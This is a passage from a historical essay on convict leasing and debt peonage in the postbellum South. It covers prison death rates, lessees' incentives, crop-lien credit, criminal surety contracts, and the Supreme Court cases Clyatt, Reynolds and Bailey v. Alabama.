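P. D. Sims, a Tennessee physician, made the broadest comparison, collecting several years of reports from thirty-nine state prisons and presenting the results to the National Prison Congress in 1886. The table's Alabama rates for 1896 are calculated from two years of deaths and the number of prisoners at the end of the period.

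| Prisoners | Average or final number | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 28 prisons without leasing (Sims) | 16,839 | 1.5% |
| 11 prisons with leasing (Sims) | 10,213 | 6.4% |
| Alabama state prisoners in mines, to 1896 | 1,710 | 6.8% (233 deaths in two years) |
| Alabama county prisoners in mines, to 1896 | 745 | 12.1% (181 deaths in two years) |

According to Sims's figures, leased prisoners died at a little over four times the rate of other prisoners. If the rates had been the same, about 500 fewer leased prisoners would have died each year. Brinkley and Ehsan both put the ratio at about ten to one, but Sims's data do not support that as an average.

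Death rates in some camps were far above average. Adamson reports that 36% of the men at Alabama's Milner coal mine died in 1883, and that the annual death rate reached 53% in the camps of the Greenwood and Augusta Railroad. Also in 1883, an Alabama physician estimated that most convicts died within three years. That would require more than 20% to die each year, so his estimate fits the worst camps but not leased prisoners in general.

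The Encyclopedia of Alabama gives a lower death rate for the state's prisoners, between 4% and 5% a year. Its count of deaths before 1896 implies a higher rate for prisoners in the mines, and that count may be incomplete because companies often sent sick and dying men home.

In 1911 an explosion at the Banner mine in Alabama killed 128 men, nearly all of them Black county prisoners. The Encyclopedia of Alabama counts 123 such prisoners among the dead, and the Equal Justice Initiative counts 125. The disaster strengthened demands to take prisoners out of the mines, but the legislature did not do so until 1928.

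### "One dies, get another"

Mancini argues that lessees had less financial reason than slave owners to keep their workers alive. A slave owner lost a valuable asset when a slave died. A lessee could replace a dead convict with another at little cost, so money spent on food, medicine or safety mostly reduced his profit. South Carolina's prison warden admitted in 1880 that fewer convicts would have been hurt or killed if they had been "property having a value to preserve".

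In an invented example, better roof supports in a mine cost $10 a year per worker and cut the yearly risk of death from 6% to 3%, and replacing a convict costs the lessee $50 in lost work and training. A forty-year-old enslaved man cost about $650 in 1850, according to Binder.

Expected saving for the owner: 0.03 × $650 = $19.50

Expected saving for the lessee: 0.03 × $50 = $1.50

Before the war, a mining company that owned slaves would buy mine supports to protect them. A company that hired slaves would do the same, because it had to compensate the owner if a slave died in an accident. Companies that leased convicts did not buy supports, because they owed nobody compensation when a convict died.

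Sims's figures fit this argument but do not prove it. Prisons without leasing did not own their inmates either, so they lost no capital when one died, yet only 1.5% of their prisoners died each year. Southern camps also had more malaria, and mining and railway building were more dangerous than prison workshops. A lack of ownership became deadly when combined with dangerous work, a private employer who wanted to cut costs and a government that did not supervise him.

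Supervision seems to have made a large difference in Alabama. Mining companies owned neither state nor county prisoners, so they had the same financial reason to neglect both. But county prisoners died at nearly twice the rate of state prisoners. From 1885 Reginald Dawson, the state's chief inspector, and his two colleagues regularly visited the state prisoners. They reduced workloads and punishments, and gave each prisoner a card showing his release date. County prisoners had much less protection. Thomas Parke, a county health officer, reported in 1895 that 90 of every 1,000 prisoners died at Coalburg, a mine that used county prisoners. The two groups often worked in different mines, so inspection may not explain the whole difference in death rates.

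Some lessees valued particular convicts. Coal companies in Alabama often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners, who were expensive to replace. A company could keep a skilled miner by delaying his release as well as by keeping him healthy. Because his sentence would eventually end, the company had less reason than a slave owner to care about his health ten years later.

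The incentive argument is about how long workers survived, and it does not imply that slavery was kinder. Slaveholders protected the value of people they could hold for life and whose children they could sell.

### Where Georgia's prisoners came from

In *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South*, the sociologist Christopher Muller used county data from Georgia to test whether plantation counties sent the most people to prison, as one would expect if planters had used leasing to replace their slaves. Fifteen years after the war, the state imprisoned Black people at more than twelve times the rate of white people, but the rate for Black men varied greatly between counties.

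Black men were most likely to end up in the lease system where they had escaped dependence on white landowners. Imprisonment for property crimes was higher in urban counties and in counties where Black people had acquired a good deal of land. Muller argues that large landowners who had rebuilt a dependent farm workforce had little reason to use the lease system to punish their workers.

Planters could use the threat of arrest to keep sharecroppers at work, but they had reason to keep them out of the convict camps. Georgia leased most of its convicts to railways, mines and brickworks, so a planter lost a sharecropper's labour for years if the man was convicted of a felony.

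The pattern alone does not explain why officials imprisoned more people in some counties than in others. Towns had more police and more goods to steal, and white residents may have resented Black landowners or feared their independence. But the study suggests that leasing was not simply a substitute for plantation labour. Planters already had contracts, debts and enticement laws to control farm workers. Leasing mainly took people whom those methods did not control and supplied them to industry.

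### What powers a lessee had

Like the contractor in Ruffin's case, a lessee could hold a prisoner, command him and take what he produced until the sentence ended (powers 1 to 3). Court costs in the county system or a false report of bad conduct could lengthen the term.

Lessees also regained an owner's power to punish without going to court (power 4), which the Black Codes had mostly given to magistrates. In 1881 Georgia tried to limit abuse by allowing only one man in each camp, who became known as the "whipping boss", to administer punishment. Ehsan reports about a thousand recorded whippings at Brown's mines between 1901 and 1904, more than half of them for avoiding work or other labour offences.

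Guards shot runaways or used dogs to recapture them (power 5). Subleasing gave lessees part of the power to transfer people (power 6), and the state exercised the rest by choosing who received the prisoners. The lease gave lessees no claim to a prisoner's children (power 7).

Prisoners fought these powers from inside the camps. On 12 July 1886, 109 men at Brown's mines in Dade County, Georgia, barricaded themselves in their quarters and went on strike. They demanded better food, an end to whipping and the dismissal of a cruel overseer. A legislative committee later confirmed their complaints about the whipping boss and recommended his removal. The next year, Brown defended the strap in testimony that *Senator Joseph Brown Defends Convict Leasing* reproduces. He blamed public sympathy for making convicts "much more insubordinate". Other prisoners loaded slate into coal carts to meet their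 quotas or pretended to be ill.

### Why leasing ended

Leasing ended at different times and for different reasons. Mancini (1996), in *One Dies, Get Another*, attributes its end mainly to rising lease prices and years of economic decline, and considers moral opposition a minor cause. Brinkley adds that political reform opened the bidding to more competition, until a convict cost about as much as a free worker.

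Mancini has good evidence that moral protest was not the main cause of leasing's end, because the public knew about the abuses for decades. In 1870 a prisoner told a Georgia legislative committee about seeing an overseer whip a sick man for refusing to work. The man died within minutes. Two years later the legislature reduced supervision of the camps. In 1878 Robert Alston, who chaired the state House's penitentiary committee, proposed new controls on the lessees, but opponents warned that a walled prison would ruin taxpayers. According to Brinkley, newspapers in every leasing state reported abuses within two years of the first leases and repeated the reports at almost every election.

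Several pressures led Georgia's legislators to outlaw convict leasing in 1908. A depression in 1907 had reduced the demand for convicts, and Governor Hoke Smith's supporters wanted reform. A legislative investigation that year revealed brutality, but legislators were more concerned about corruption and lost state revenue. Protest probably helped at this point because the lessees had less to lose from a ban.

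Free miners played a much larger part in Tennessee. Brinkley reports that their pay fell from $1.25 to 50 cents per ton of coal wherever mines used convicts, and that TCI admitted using convicts mainly to break strikes and weaken unions. In 1891 miners began an armed revolt, the Coal Creek War, which lasted more than a year. They attacked and burned the stockades that held the convicts, according to *Convict leasing* in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia. It dates the end of leasing in Tennessee to 1894, while Brinkley gives 1896. The revolt exposed employers to a risk that lease prices did not reflect, since they could lose a prison and all its convicts overnight.

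Alabama is harder to explain with the theory that leasing ended when it stopped being profitable. TCI gave up convict labour in 1912, but the state took over the management of prison mines and sold the coal itself. *The Abolition of the Convict Lease System in Alabama, 1913-1928* (Clark, 1949) traces the state's reliance on leasing to a belief that prisons should pay for themselves. The prisons still made a net profit of $3.3 million in the four years to 1926, shortly before leasing ended.

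By the mid-1920s, Alabama needed the income from convict leasing less, which made the practice much easier to give up. The state's total revenue more than doubled, from $49.7 million in the four years to 1922 to $103.3 million in the next four, while the share that came from convicts fell from 7% to 3%. In 1924 a prisoner died after being tortured in a vat of boiling water, which led to an investigation and further attempts to end the system. Alabama stopped leasing convicts in 1928.

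### Chain gangs and prison farms

States continued to force prisoners to work after leasing ended. Macmillan's timeline lists Mississippi as the first Southern state to abolish leasing, in 1894. Mississippi moved its prisoners to state-owned cotton plantations, the best known of them at Parchman. The Carolinas put prisoners to work on state farms and county roads.

Georgia's counties had wanted convicts for road building before the state abolished leasing in 1908. In 1894 a civil engineer from the state university recommended using them, but private companies held almost all of the roughly 2,000 felons. In 1903 the legislature let counties use felons with sentences of less than five years. After leasing ended, chain gangs spread quickly, and by 1911 the state's prison commission counted convict road crews in 135 of 146 counties.

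Chain gangs met the demand that Representative Kasson had made in 1867, because public officers now held the prisoners and private employers could no longer buy or rent them. The state could still command and punish them, however. Prisoners and investigators kept reporting brutal treatment for decades, and Georgia did not abolish its chain gangs until the 1940s, under Governor Ellis Arnall.

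## Debt peonage and the purchase of fines

Planters had reason to keep sharecroppers out of the convict camps, and debt gave them another way to hold on to workers. A sharecropper who was in debt but could still leave was not a peon.

### Borrowing against the crop

Sharecropping suited landowners who had no cash for wages. Sharecroppers ran 32% of Georgia's farms by 1880 and 37% by 1910, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. A family that brought only its labour might get just a third of the crop, and one with a mule slightly more. Families received their share in the autumn but needed food, clothes and seed months earlier.

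Banks rarely lent to such families. *Credit Merchandising in the Postbellum American South* (Molinari 2002) explains that a federal law of 1863 required every national bank to have at least $50,000 in capital, too much for most rural areas. In 1900 the cotton states had one bank for every 17,548 people, compared with one for every 7,337 nationwide. Country stores lent instead. Northern wholesalers gave the stores six months to a year to pay for their stock, so the stores could let farmers pay after the harvest. On the largest plantations, the landowner ran the store.

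Stores that sold to sharecroppers on credit needed security, but sharecroppers had no land to mortgage. So all the cotton-planting states passed crop lien laws, which let a farmer pledge a crop he had not yet grown. The lien gave the lender a claim on the cotton but no right to the farmer's labour, though it could still influence what he planted. The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch argued in a 1977 book that merchants lent only to customers who grew cotton. A family that grew cotton instead of corn had to buy more of its food on credit.

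Usury laws limited interest rates, so stores charged one price for cash and a higher one for credit. Rural NC History (2015) reproduces a complaint that lists flour at $4.50 for cash and $6.50 on credit, corn at 75 cents and $1.25, and guano, a fertiliser, at $19 and $25. The writer put the overall difference at about 40% for six to eight months' credit, or 60% to 80% a year. These are one person's figures, but Ransom and Sutch estimated an average of 60% a year.

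They blamed the high prices on local monopolies, because stores were on average 5.5 to 9 miles apart, too far for most customers to compare prices. Critics replied that opening a store took little capital and many people did it, so competition should have lowered prices. Some thought the 60% estimate was too high, and others thought the stores were charging for the real risk that customers wouldn't pay. If one customer in five paid nothing, for example, a store would have to raise its prices by 25% to break even. Molinari suggests that high prices could survive competition because new merchants took them as a sign that local farmers were bad risks.

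### How a debt grew from year to year

The account followed a simple rule:

Next year's debt = this year's debt + interest + supplies − earnings

The debt shrinks only if the family earns more than its supplies and interest cost. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a family owes $50 after the harvest and pays 10% a year on any debt it carries over. Its share of the cotton is worth $120, and its supplies would cost $100 in cash.

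| Situation | Charge for supplies | Credit for the crop | Debt after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash prices, honest books | $100 | $120 | $35.00 | $18.50 | $0.35 |
| Credit prices 40% higher, honest books | $140 | $120 | $75.00 | $102.50 | $132.75 |
| Cash prices, false books | $110 | $108 | $57.00 | $64.70 | $73.17 |

In the last row, the landowner charges fair prices but undervalues the cotton by 10% and adds $10 for goods the family never bought. These small false entries make the debt grow, when the family would otherwise have almost paid it off in three years.

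Landowners had plenty of opportunity to make such entries. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia, many sharecroppers could not read, few had a chance to check the books, and landowners often forced them to sell their cotton either to the landowner or to the local merchant. The same person could then set the prices of both what the family bought and what it sold.

A good year could still clear the account. If the family in the second row earned $200 in the first year, it would finish with $5 left. *Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia* (Fishback, 1989) found in state agricultural data that higher incomes reduced debt and that farmers who relied on bought supplies were more likely to owe money.

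A planter could profit from a debt that a family could not pay if he had a way to make them stay, because he would get another year's work without outbidding his neighbours. An ordinary merchant would gain little from the same debt and would eventually stop lending.

### New Mexico and the Peonage Act of 1867

Congress first dealt with peonage in New Mexico Territory, which had inherited it from Spain and Mexico. In *Peonage Cases* (1903), the federal judge Thomas Jones described the system to an Alabama grand jury. A worker took an advance and agreed with a master on the type of work, the pay and the length of service. At first the worker could leave whenever he repaid what he owed, and a new employer could pay the debt for him. The master could also sell the rest of the worker's service to anyone who would pay off the debt.

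Later laws made the agreement much harder to escape. A worker could leave only if the master agreed or had given him a good reason, such as injuring him seriously or keeping accounts the worker could not understand. Even then, he had to pay what he owed. If he refused to work and could not pay, a court could order the sheriff to hire him out to the highest bidder.

After the Thirteenth Amendment, territorial courts freed peons who applied to them, but the system continued. Jones says some peons went back to masters who would feed and clothe their families. Army officers forced others to return, especially Native Americans. According to the history website What It Means to Be American, masters also argued that peonage was legal because it was strictly voluntary and the amendment banned only involuntary servitude.

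Congress removed that argument on 2 March 1867 with the *Peonage Act of 1867*, which abolished peonage in New Mexico and everywhere else in the country and voided any law or custom that enforced the "voluntary or involuntary service" of peons. Anyone who held a person in peonage, arrested someone to place them in it, or returned someone to it faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, one to five years in prison, or both. Soifer's *Federal Protection, Paternalism, and the Virtually Forgotten Prohibition of Voluntary Peonage* argues that Congress deliberately went further than the amendment's ban by including voluntary service. The provision is still in force almost unchanged.

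The Peonage Act of 1867 was not enforced in the South for three decades. Karnes (2000), in *Law, Labor, and Land in the Postbellum Cotton South*, identifies the 1898 prosecution of William Eberhart in Georgia as the region's first federal peonage case.

### Clyatt v. United States

In February 1901 Samuel Clyatt, a partner in a Georgia firm, went to Levy County, Florida, to seize Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, two Black men who he said owed the firm money. EBSCO's *Peonage and the Supreme Court* describes his party as three armed white men. The party had warrants from a Georgia magistrate accusing Gordon and Ridley of larceny, and took both men back to Georgia by force. A federal jury convicted Clyatt under the Peonage Act, and the judge sentenced him to four years' hard labour.

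Clyatt's appeal produced the standard legal definition of peonage. In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), Justice David Brewer of the U.S. Supreme Court defined it as "compulsory service, based upon the indebtedness of the peon to the master". The definition applied whether or not the worker had originally agreed to the arrangement. Someone working off a debt is a peon if law or force makes him continue, even though he could free himself by paying. He is not a peon if he can quit at any time and risks only a lawsuit for damages.

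This definition largely settled whether consent at the start could justify compulsion later. In 1897 the Court had held a sailor to his contract. Brewer mentioned that case as a possible exception and said he did not need to decide how far such exceptions went.

The Court also upheld the act. The Fourteenth Amendment mainly restrains states, but the Thirteenth forbids slavery and involuntary servitude whoever imposes them. Congress could therefore punish a private employer directly, even if no state law supported what he had done.

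Clyatt still won his appeal, because prosecutors had charged him only with *returning* the men to peonage. Brewer reasoned that a person cannot be returned to a condition he was never in. The evidence showed that Gordon and Ridley had owed money and left Georgia, but not that anyone had forced them to work there, or even that they had worked for their creditor. The Court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

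The act made arresting a person to place him in peonage a separate offence, and that charge would have fitted the evidence much better. Brewer accepted that the larceny warrants were almost certainly an excuse to make the men work off a debt. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the jury had enough evidence to convict anyway, in a case that disclosed "barbarities of the worst kind". The decision gave prosecutors a strong law, but it also meant that proving a debt and a kidnapping might not be enough if they charged the wrong offence.

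### Paying a convict's fine

Employers could also acquire a worker's debt from a criminal court. Under criminal surety, an employer paid a convicted person's fine and court costs, and the convict signed a contract to work them off. Because the convict had to sign, the arrangement looked more like an ordinary job than the system under Mississippi's 1865 code, in which sheriffs auctioned offenders' labour without their consent.

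These debts could be large compared with farm wages. In 1901 Jackson Morrison, a Black farm worker in Georgia, owed the state $100, probably because of a petty charge, according to AAIHS's *Mentha Morrison*. At $6 a month, the rate in the best-known Alabama contracts, he would have needed almost seventeen months to work off the debt.

Under Alabama's code, a court could let a defendant convicted of a minor offence accept the fine and costs as a debt if someone else guaranteed payment. The defendant signed a contract in open court, with the judge's approval, to work for the guarantor, or surety. Leaving without a good excuse was a new crime. The fine for it had to be at least as large as the employer's loss and could reach $500, and the employer received his damages from it. A worker who could not pay the new fine and costs needed another surety.

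### Ed Rivers and E. W. Fields

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1914) sets out what happened to two men who signed such contracts in Alabama in 1910.

| | Ed Rivers | E. W. Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Petty larceny | Selling mortgaged property |
| Fine | $15.00 | $50.00 |
| Court costs | $43.75 | $69.70 |
| Total debt | $58.75 | $119.70 |
| Longest term of hard labour for the county | 68 days | About 113 days |
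| Term under the surety contract | 9 months 24 days | 19 months 29 days |
| Time worked before quitting | About a month | About two months |

Rivers's contract put him on J. A. Reynolds's plantation at $6 a month plus board, lodging and clothing:

$58.75 ÷ $6 a month = 9.8 months

The county would have held him for ten days for the fine and another 58 for the costs, crediting him with 75 cents a day towards the costs. Reynolds credited him with about 20 cents a day, so the contract lasted more than four times as long as the county's sentence would have.

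Rivers stopped work on 6 June, and Reynolds had him arrested. The court fined him one cent for breaking the contract. Since the fine had to cover the employer's loss, this implies that Reynolds had lost no more than a cent. But the costs of the new case came to $87.05, so Rivers signed a contract with another surety, G. W. Broughton:

$87.06 ÷ $6 a month = 14.5 months

After a month of work, Rivers faced a longer term than he had started with, nearly all of it to pay for his own prosecution. (The opinion also gives the second debt as $87.75 in costs and the term as two days longer, but the lower figure fits the wage.) If he had served Broughton's full term, he would have worked more than fifteen months in all because of a $15 fine that the state treated as worth ten days of labour.

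Broughton was also the surety for Fields, who began work in July 1910 and refused to continue in September. Broughton had him arrested too.

Signing a contract like this was not necessarily foolish, even when it meant ten months on a farm instead of 68 days of hard labour for the county. Hard labour could mean a coal mine, and county prisoners in Alabama's mines had died at a rate of about 12% a year in the mid-1890s. At that rate, 68 days carried a risk of death of about 2%. Not every county sent prisoners to the mines, but the possibility was a reason to sign. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes instead attributed such contracts to the character of those who signed them, writing that "impulsive people with little intelligence or foresight" would grasp at anything that relieved present pain.

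### Why the Supreme Court rejected the contracts

Federal prosecutors charged Reynolds and Broughton with holding the men in peonage. In *United States v. Reynolds*, the trial judge, Toulmin (1914), found that Reynolds had committed no offence. He noted that prosecutors had not alleged that Rivers ever started work under the second contract.

Before the Supreme Court, Alabama's lawyers relied on the punishment exception. They argued that the state could have made Rivers work because it had convicted him, and that the surety had simply taken over the state's right to his labour. They also called the law humane, because a worker who kept his contract was "practically a free man".

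The Court ruled unanimously against them, with one justice not taking part. Justice William Day agreed that a state could make convicts work for its own benefit. But Reynolds had paid the fine and costs, so the state had its money and Rivers now owed Reynolds. Reynolds and Rivers had set the length and pay themselves, and the state would arrest Rivers for breaking that private agreement, not for the original theft. Day held that constant fear of prison compelled the work as effectively as seizing the worker would have. He wrote that a man who kept quitting could find himself "chained to an ever-turning wheel of servitude".

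Holmes agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He believed a state could make it a crime to break a reasonable labour contract, but he thought Alabama's legislators must have expected their laws to lead to a series of contracts, each longer than the last.

In the encyclopedia entry *Peonage Cases*, Somin considers the surety laws less clearly unconstitutional than Alabama's law against taking an advance and leaving, which the Court had struck down three years earlier in *Bailey v. Alabama*. The punishment exception made *Reynolds* the harder case. Day's answer is persuasive because the surety contract bore so little relation to the sentence. It is hard to describe a penalty as the state's punishment for theft when a planter's wage offer could change it from 68 days to almost ten months.

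The ruling did not end convict leasing, and Alabama's counties could still hire out prisoners until 1928. A defendant without money could no longer sign a private contract and might be sent to a mine instead.

### How common was peonage?

Nobody counted peons, and estimates from the time differ widely. In 1903 Jones told his grand jury that the violations known so far involved about twenty offenders in two places. According to American Heritage, an experienced investigator estimated in 1907 that a third of large planters were holding Black workers in peonage and having those who left arrested.

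Jones was describing offenders known near the start of an inquiry, while the investigator was guessing at the total. Even if the investigator was right, a third of large planters did not necessarily hold a third of farm workers, since small farms employed many people and a planter might use force against only some of his workers.

Location may explain part of the difference. The federal prosecutor for Montgomery, Alabama, visited Washington to discuss the peonage cases, and the Ann Arbor Argus-Democrat's *Peonage Quite Common* reported that the practice was rare near cities and large towns but "quite common" in some thinly populated areas. Workers there had fewer other employers to run to and were further from anyone who might report a crime.

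The laws that made peonage possible were widespread. In *Peonage*, a pamphlet from the period, Hershaw counted at least six states, and probably ten, with laws that could force people to work. He included laws on vagrancy, enticement and recruiters as well as labour and surety contracts, but his count doesn't measure how often employers used them.

Economic historians have better data, but they often use "debt peonage" in a different sense, to mean a farmer's dependence on the same store for credit year after year. Fishback found that debt left over after the harvest was "not a major problem" in Georgia in the 1880s. Ransom and Sutch returned to the question in a later essay with the same title as their book, *One Kind of Freedom*. Using records of 11,202 farms, they concluded that 30% of farms in the cotton regions were locked into growing cotton and that another 16% grew too much food to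 try to stay out of debt.

These results partly conflict. If credit had locked farmers into growing cotton, those who had relied on bought supplies in the past should have planted more of it, but Fishback found no such effect in Georgia. Neither study measured compulsion, however. A farmer could be locked into growing cotton without being a peon under Brewer's definition, and a planter could forcibly hold a worker who owed only a few dollars.

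Debt does not usually seem to have tied share tenants to a farm. Reed College's *Sharecropping and the Predatory Practices of the South* cites the historian Edward Ayers, who found that more than half of share tenants stayed on each farm for a year or less. Those with the largest debts were the most likely to leave. But leaving made it harder to get credit on tolerable terms, because a farmer needed a good local reputation for that and lost it when he moved away.

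Most sharecroppers were probably not peons for most of their working lives. But a very large number could have been, and people held by force on remote plantations are the least likely to appear in these records. A neighbour's arrest could also discourage others from leaving.

Sources also disagree about what the Supreme Court's rulings achieved. Somin says that complaints of peonage fell after *Bailey* and that several states repealed their peonage laws or stopped enforcing them. He thinks the rulings helped workers move, although better education, cheaper transport and Northern jobs also mattered. According to EBSCO, the decisions had "no discernible effect" on peonage. Fewer complaints could mean that peonage had declined or that workers no longer expected help. The repeal of laws is firmer evidence that employers lost some official support, though peonage continued for decades.

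### Which powers a creditor gained

A creditor who could compel service regained the power to hold a worker (power 1) for as long as the debt lasted. A planter could extend that time indefinitely by keeping false books or having the worker prosecuted again. This brought peonage closer to lifelong service than an apprenticeship or a convict lease with a release date, although in principle the worker could end it at any time by paying the debt.

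The creditor also directed the work and kept what it produced (powers 2 and 3). Part of the work's value went towards the debt, but at $6 a month the planter kept much of it. Under the surety laws he needed a court to punish a worker (power 4), but he could start the case himself. Clyatt's expedition to Florida was a private attempt at recapture (power 5), using larceny warrants in place of the old fugitive slave laws.

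Debts also made it possible to transfer people (power 6). Masters in New Mexico openly sold a peon's remaining service. In *United States v. McClellan*, which came before Speer (1904), federal prosecutors accused the sheriff of Ware County, Georgia, and a lawyer of seizing Black citizens and selling them into forced labour. Brewer concluded that someone who inherited an estate with a peon on it would be guilty of holding the peon.

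The creditor had no claim to a peon's children (power 7). In New Mexico a peon's child was born free of the debt, and except in rare cases a father could not sign away the child's labour.

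## Bailey v. Alabama and the end of the false-pretence laws

A planter could use a debt to hold a worker only if the penalty for leaving was worse than a lawsuit. Criminal surety applied to people already convicted of a crime. For everyone else, Southern legislatures passed false-pretence labour laws, which treated it as fraud to take an advance on wages and then leave the job. Hershaw listed Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and the two Carolinas as states with criminal laws on employment contracts. The test case, Bailey v. Alabama, arose under Alabama's law.

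### From punishing fraud to punishing quitting

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) traces how Alabama's legislature changed a law that originally punished what most people would recognise as cheating. Under the state's code of 1896, a worker committed a crime if he signed a contract intending to defraud the employer, obtained money or goods through it, and then, with the same intent and without just cause, neither did the work nor paid the employer back. The penalty was the same as for theft.

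In *Ex parte Riley*, the Alabama Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud, both when the worker signed the contract and when he stopped work. Breaking a contract was not a crime in itself. The judges accepted that direct proof of intent was rare, so they allowed juries to infer it from the circumstances, but not to guess. Prosecutors could probably convict a man who collected advances from three planters for the same season, but they would struggle to convict one who had worked for two months and left after a quarrel.

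In 1901 the Alabama legislature made it an offence for a worker under a written contract to leave without the employer's consent and sign a similar contract elsewhere without telling the new employer about the first. Judge Thomas Jones held the act unconstitutional in the *Peonage Cases* of 1903, and the Alabama Supreme Court later struck it down for interfering with freedom of contract.

In 1903 legislators amended the fraud law, keeping the requirement of intent but making the failure to work or repay, without just cause, prima facie evidence of it. The Alabama Supreme Court later acknowledged that the difficulty of proving intent after *Riley* had prompted the change. In 1907 the legislature extended the law to tenants who rented land. It also changed the penalty. Offenders, previously punished as for theft, now faced a fine of twice the employer's loss, up to $300. Half the fine went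 to the county and half to the employer, who could thus use a criminal prosecution to recover his full loss.

The words "without just cause" protected few workers, because a reason for leaving counted only if it excused the worker under the contract. Alabama's courts made a defence harder still by not letting the accused testify about "uncommunicated motives, purpose or intention". A worker could describe what had happened, but he could not tell the jury that he had meant to do the job when he signed.

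The amended law let an employer hold a worker until the worker had repaid the advance (power 1). The employer did not have to chase or punish anyone who left, because the county would do both (powers 4 and 5).

### Alonzo Bailey's fifteen dollars

On 26 December 1907 Alonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand, agreed to work for a year on the Riverside Company's land in Montgomery County, Alabama. The company advanced him $15. His wage was $12 a month, of which he would receive $10.75 while the company kept $1.25 towards the advance:

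$15 ÷ $1.25 a month = 12 months

The debt would therefore last as long as the contract. The company charged no interest, and a loan of more than a month's wages was useful to a man without savings. But Bailey would have had to repay the balance in cash to leave early without risking prosecution. After one month he still owed $13.75, more than five weeks of take-home pay.

Bailey worked through January and for three or four days in February, then left. The trial record does not show why. A justice of the peace ordered him held for trial.

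The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* describes the unusual group that took up Bailey's case. His wife went to Edward Watts, a young Montgomery lawyer, who asked the city court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to release someone held unlawfully. The judge, William Thomas, had doubts about the law and was looking for a case to test it. Earlier rulings obliged him to refuse the writ, but he and his former law partner, Fred Ball, helped Watts appeal. Booker T. Washington, head of the Tuskegee Institute, secretly provided money and introductions. Jones, a former Confederate officer, corresponded with Washington in secret and kept President Theodore Roosevelt informed.

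Bailey's first appeal failed in December 1908, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had come too early because he had challenged the law before his trial. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called this an attempt to take a "short cut". He reasoned that prosecutors might prove a real fraud at trial and never need the presumption. He left the main question open, and allowed that a trial might show that the law worked in such a one-sided way that all of it should be struck down.

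Justices John Marshall Harlan and William Day dissented. Harlan pointed out that Alabama's highest court had already considered and rejected Bailey's constitutional objections. That ruling was ready for review, and if it was wrong, the state was holding Bailey illegally.

At the trial, prosecutors relied on the presumption that Holmes had thought they might not need. The only witness, the company's manager, described the contract and the advance and testified that Bailey had left "without just cause". Bailey's lawyer got him to state, over the prosecution's objection, that Bailey was Black. The judge read the presumption to the jury but refused to add that leaving without repaying did not by itself prove an intent to defraud.

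The jury convicted Bailey and put the company's loss at the full $15, although under the contract a month's work should have reduced the debt. The judge fined him $30 plus costs. If he did not pay, he would serve 20 days of hard labour for the fine and 116 for the costs. If the rate was 75 cents a day, as it was for Ed Rivers's court costs in 1910, Bailey's costs were about $87, nearly six times the advance.

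### Hughes's argument

On 3 January 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, judged the law by its "natural operation" rather than by the name of the crime.

Hughes began by noting that prosecutors had proved only that Bailey broke a contract and owed money, neither of which is fraud. Alabama's lawyers argued that the presumption did not require a jury to convict. Hughes replied that it allowed a jury to convict, and that Bailey's jury had done so with no other evidence of fraud. He added that the presumption could matter only when prosecutors could not show that a worker had left in suspicious circumstances, because *Riley* already allowed a jury to infer fraud from such circumstances.

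Under the law, a worker who planned a fraud but then did the work or returned the money committed no offence, which also supported this reading. Hughes concluded that, whatever its wording, the law in effect threatened people with a criminal conviction if they quit before working off a debt.

Hughes then had to show that Alabama could not use a presumption in this way. Courts had upheld many presumptions when the fact proved was rationally connected to the fact presumed and the accused had a fair chance to answer. Alabama had an arguable case under that test, because leaving soon after taking an advance can be a sign of fraud. But Hughes relied instead on the principle that a state cannot use a presumption to convict people of conduct that the Constitution prevents it from punishing. Since Alabama could not make it a crime to quit while in debt, it also could not treat quitting as sufficient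 proof of another crime.

Hughes then explained that the Thirteenth Amendment and the Peonage Act of 1867 barred Alabama from openly punishing workers for quitting. An employer could sue a worker who broke a contract, but could not force him to perform it. The worker's original consent made no difference, because otherwise any employer could evade the amendment by lending a worker a few dollars first.

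Alabama could not have authorised the company to seize Bailey and keep him until he had worked off $15, nor could it have sent constables to do it. Hughes saw no difference between physical force and the threat of prison. He quoted a South Carolina ruling that the fear of criminal punishment was "more powerful than any guard" an employer could post.

Hughes accepted that a state could sentence a criminal to forced labour, but this punishment exception did not save the law. If a state could make it a crime to refuse to work for a creditor, it could use the exception to restore the servitude that the amendment had banned.

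### Holmes's dissent

Holmes dissented, and Justice Horace Lurton joined him. Holmes offered two arguments, and the first went much further than Alabama's own lawyers had.

Holmes saw nothing unconstitutional even in a law that simply made it a crime to break a labour contract. He argued that every legal remedy for a broken promise puts pressure on people to keep their promises. A fine does this more effectively than the threat of a lawsuit, but he saw no reason why it should make a worker a slave if the threat of a lawsuit did not. A state that may impose a fine may also jail those who do not pay it, he reasoned, and the Thirteenth Amendment expressly allows forced labour in jail. In his view, peonage meant a private master keeping a worker by bodily force. He thought the state should prohibit unfair contracts, but could "throw its weight on the side of performance" when a contract was fair.

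He also thought that workers would suffer if employers could do nothing when workers broke their word, because employers would pay less for a promise they could not rely on.

Holmes's second argument was that the law punished only fraud, since a jury could still find the prima facie evidence insufficient. Anyone would suspect a plan if a man took an advance one evening and left the next morning, but Holmes expected a fair jury to acquit a man who left after eleven months. In other cases, jurors could use their knowledge of local habits. They might know that labourers commonly took advances for part of a season and then left for higher wages on a neighbouring plantation just when the planter needed them. Holmes thought the ban on testimony about motives mattered little, since a worker with a good excuse could prove it from outward facts.

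The first argument exposes a gap in the majority opinion, because Hughes never explained why the threat of prison differs in kind from the threat of a court judgment that could take everything a worker owned. The best answer is that workers like Bailey owned very little. General Swayne had conceded in the 1860s that suing a freedman was practically useless unless the employer still owed him wages. A man with no property could ignore a judgment for $15, so a criminal penalty was often the only legal pressure strong enough to keep him at work. It did not merely "intensify" an existing pressure, as Holmes put it.

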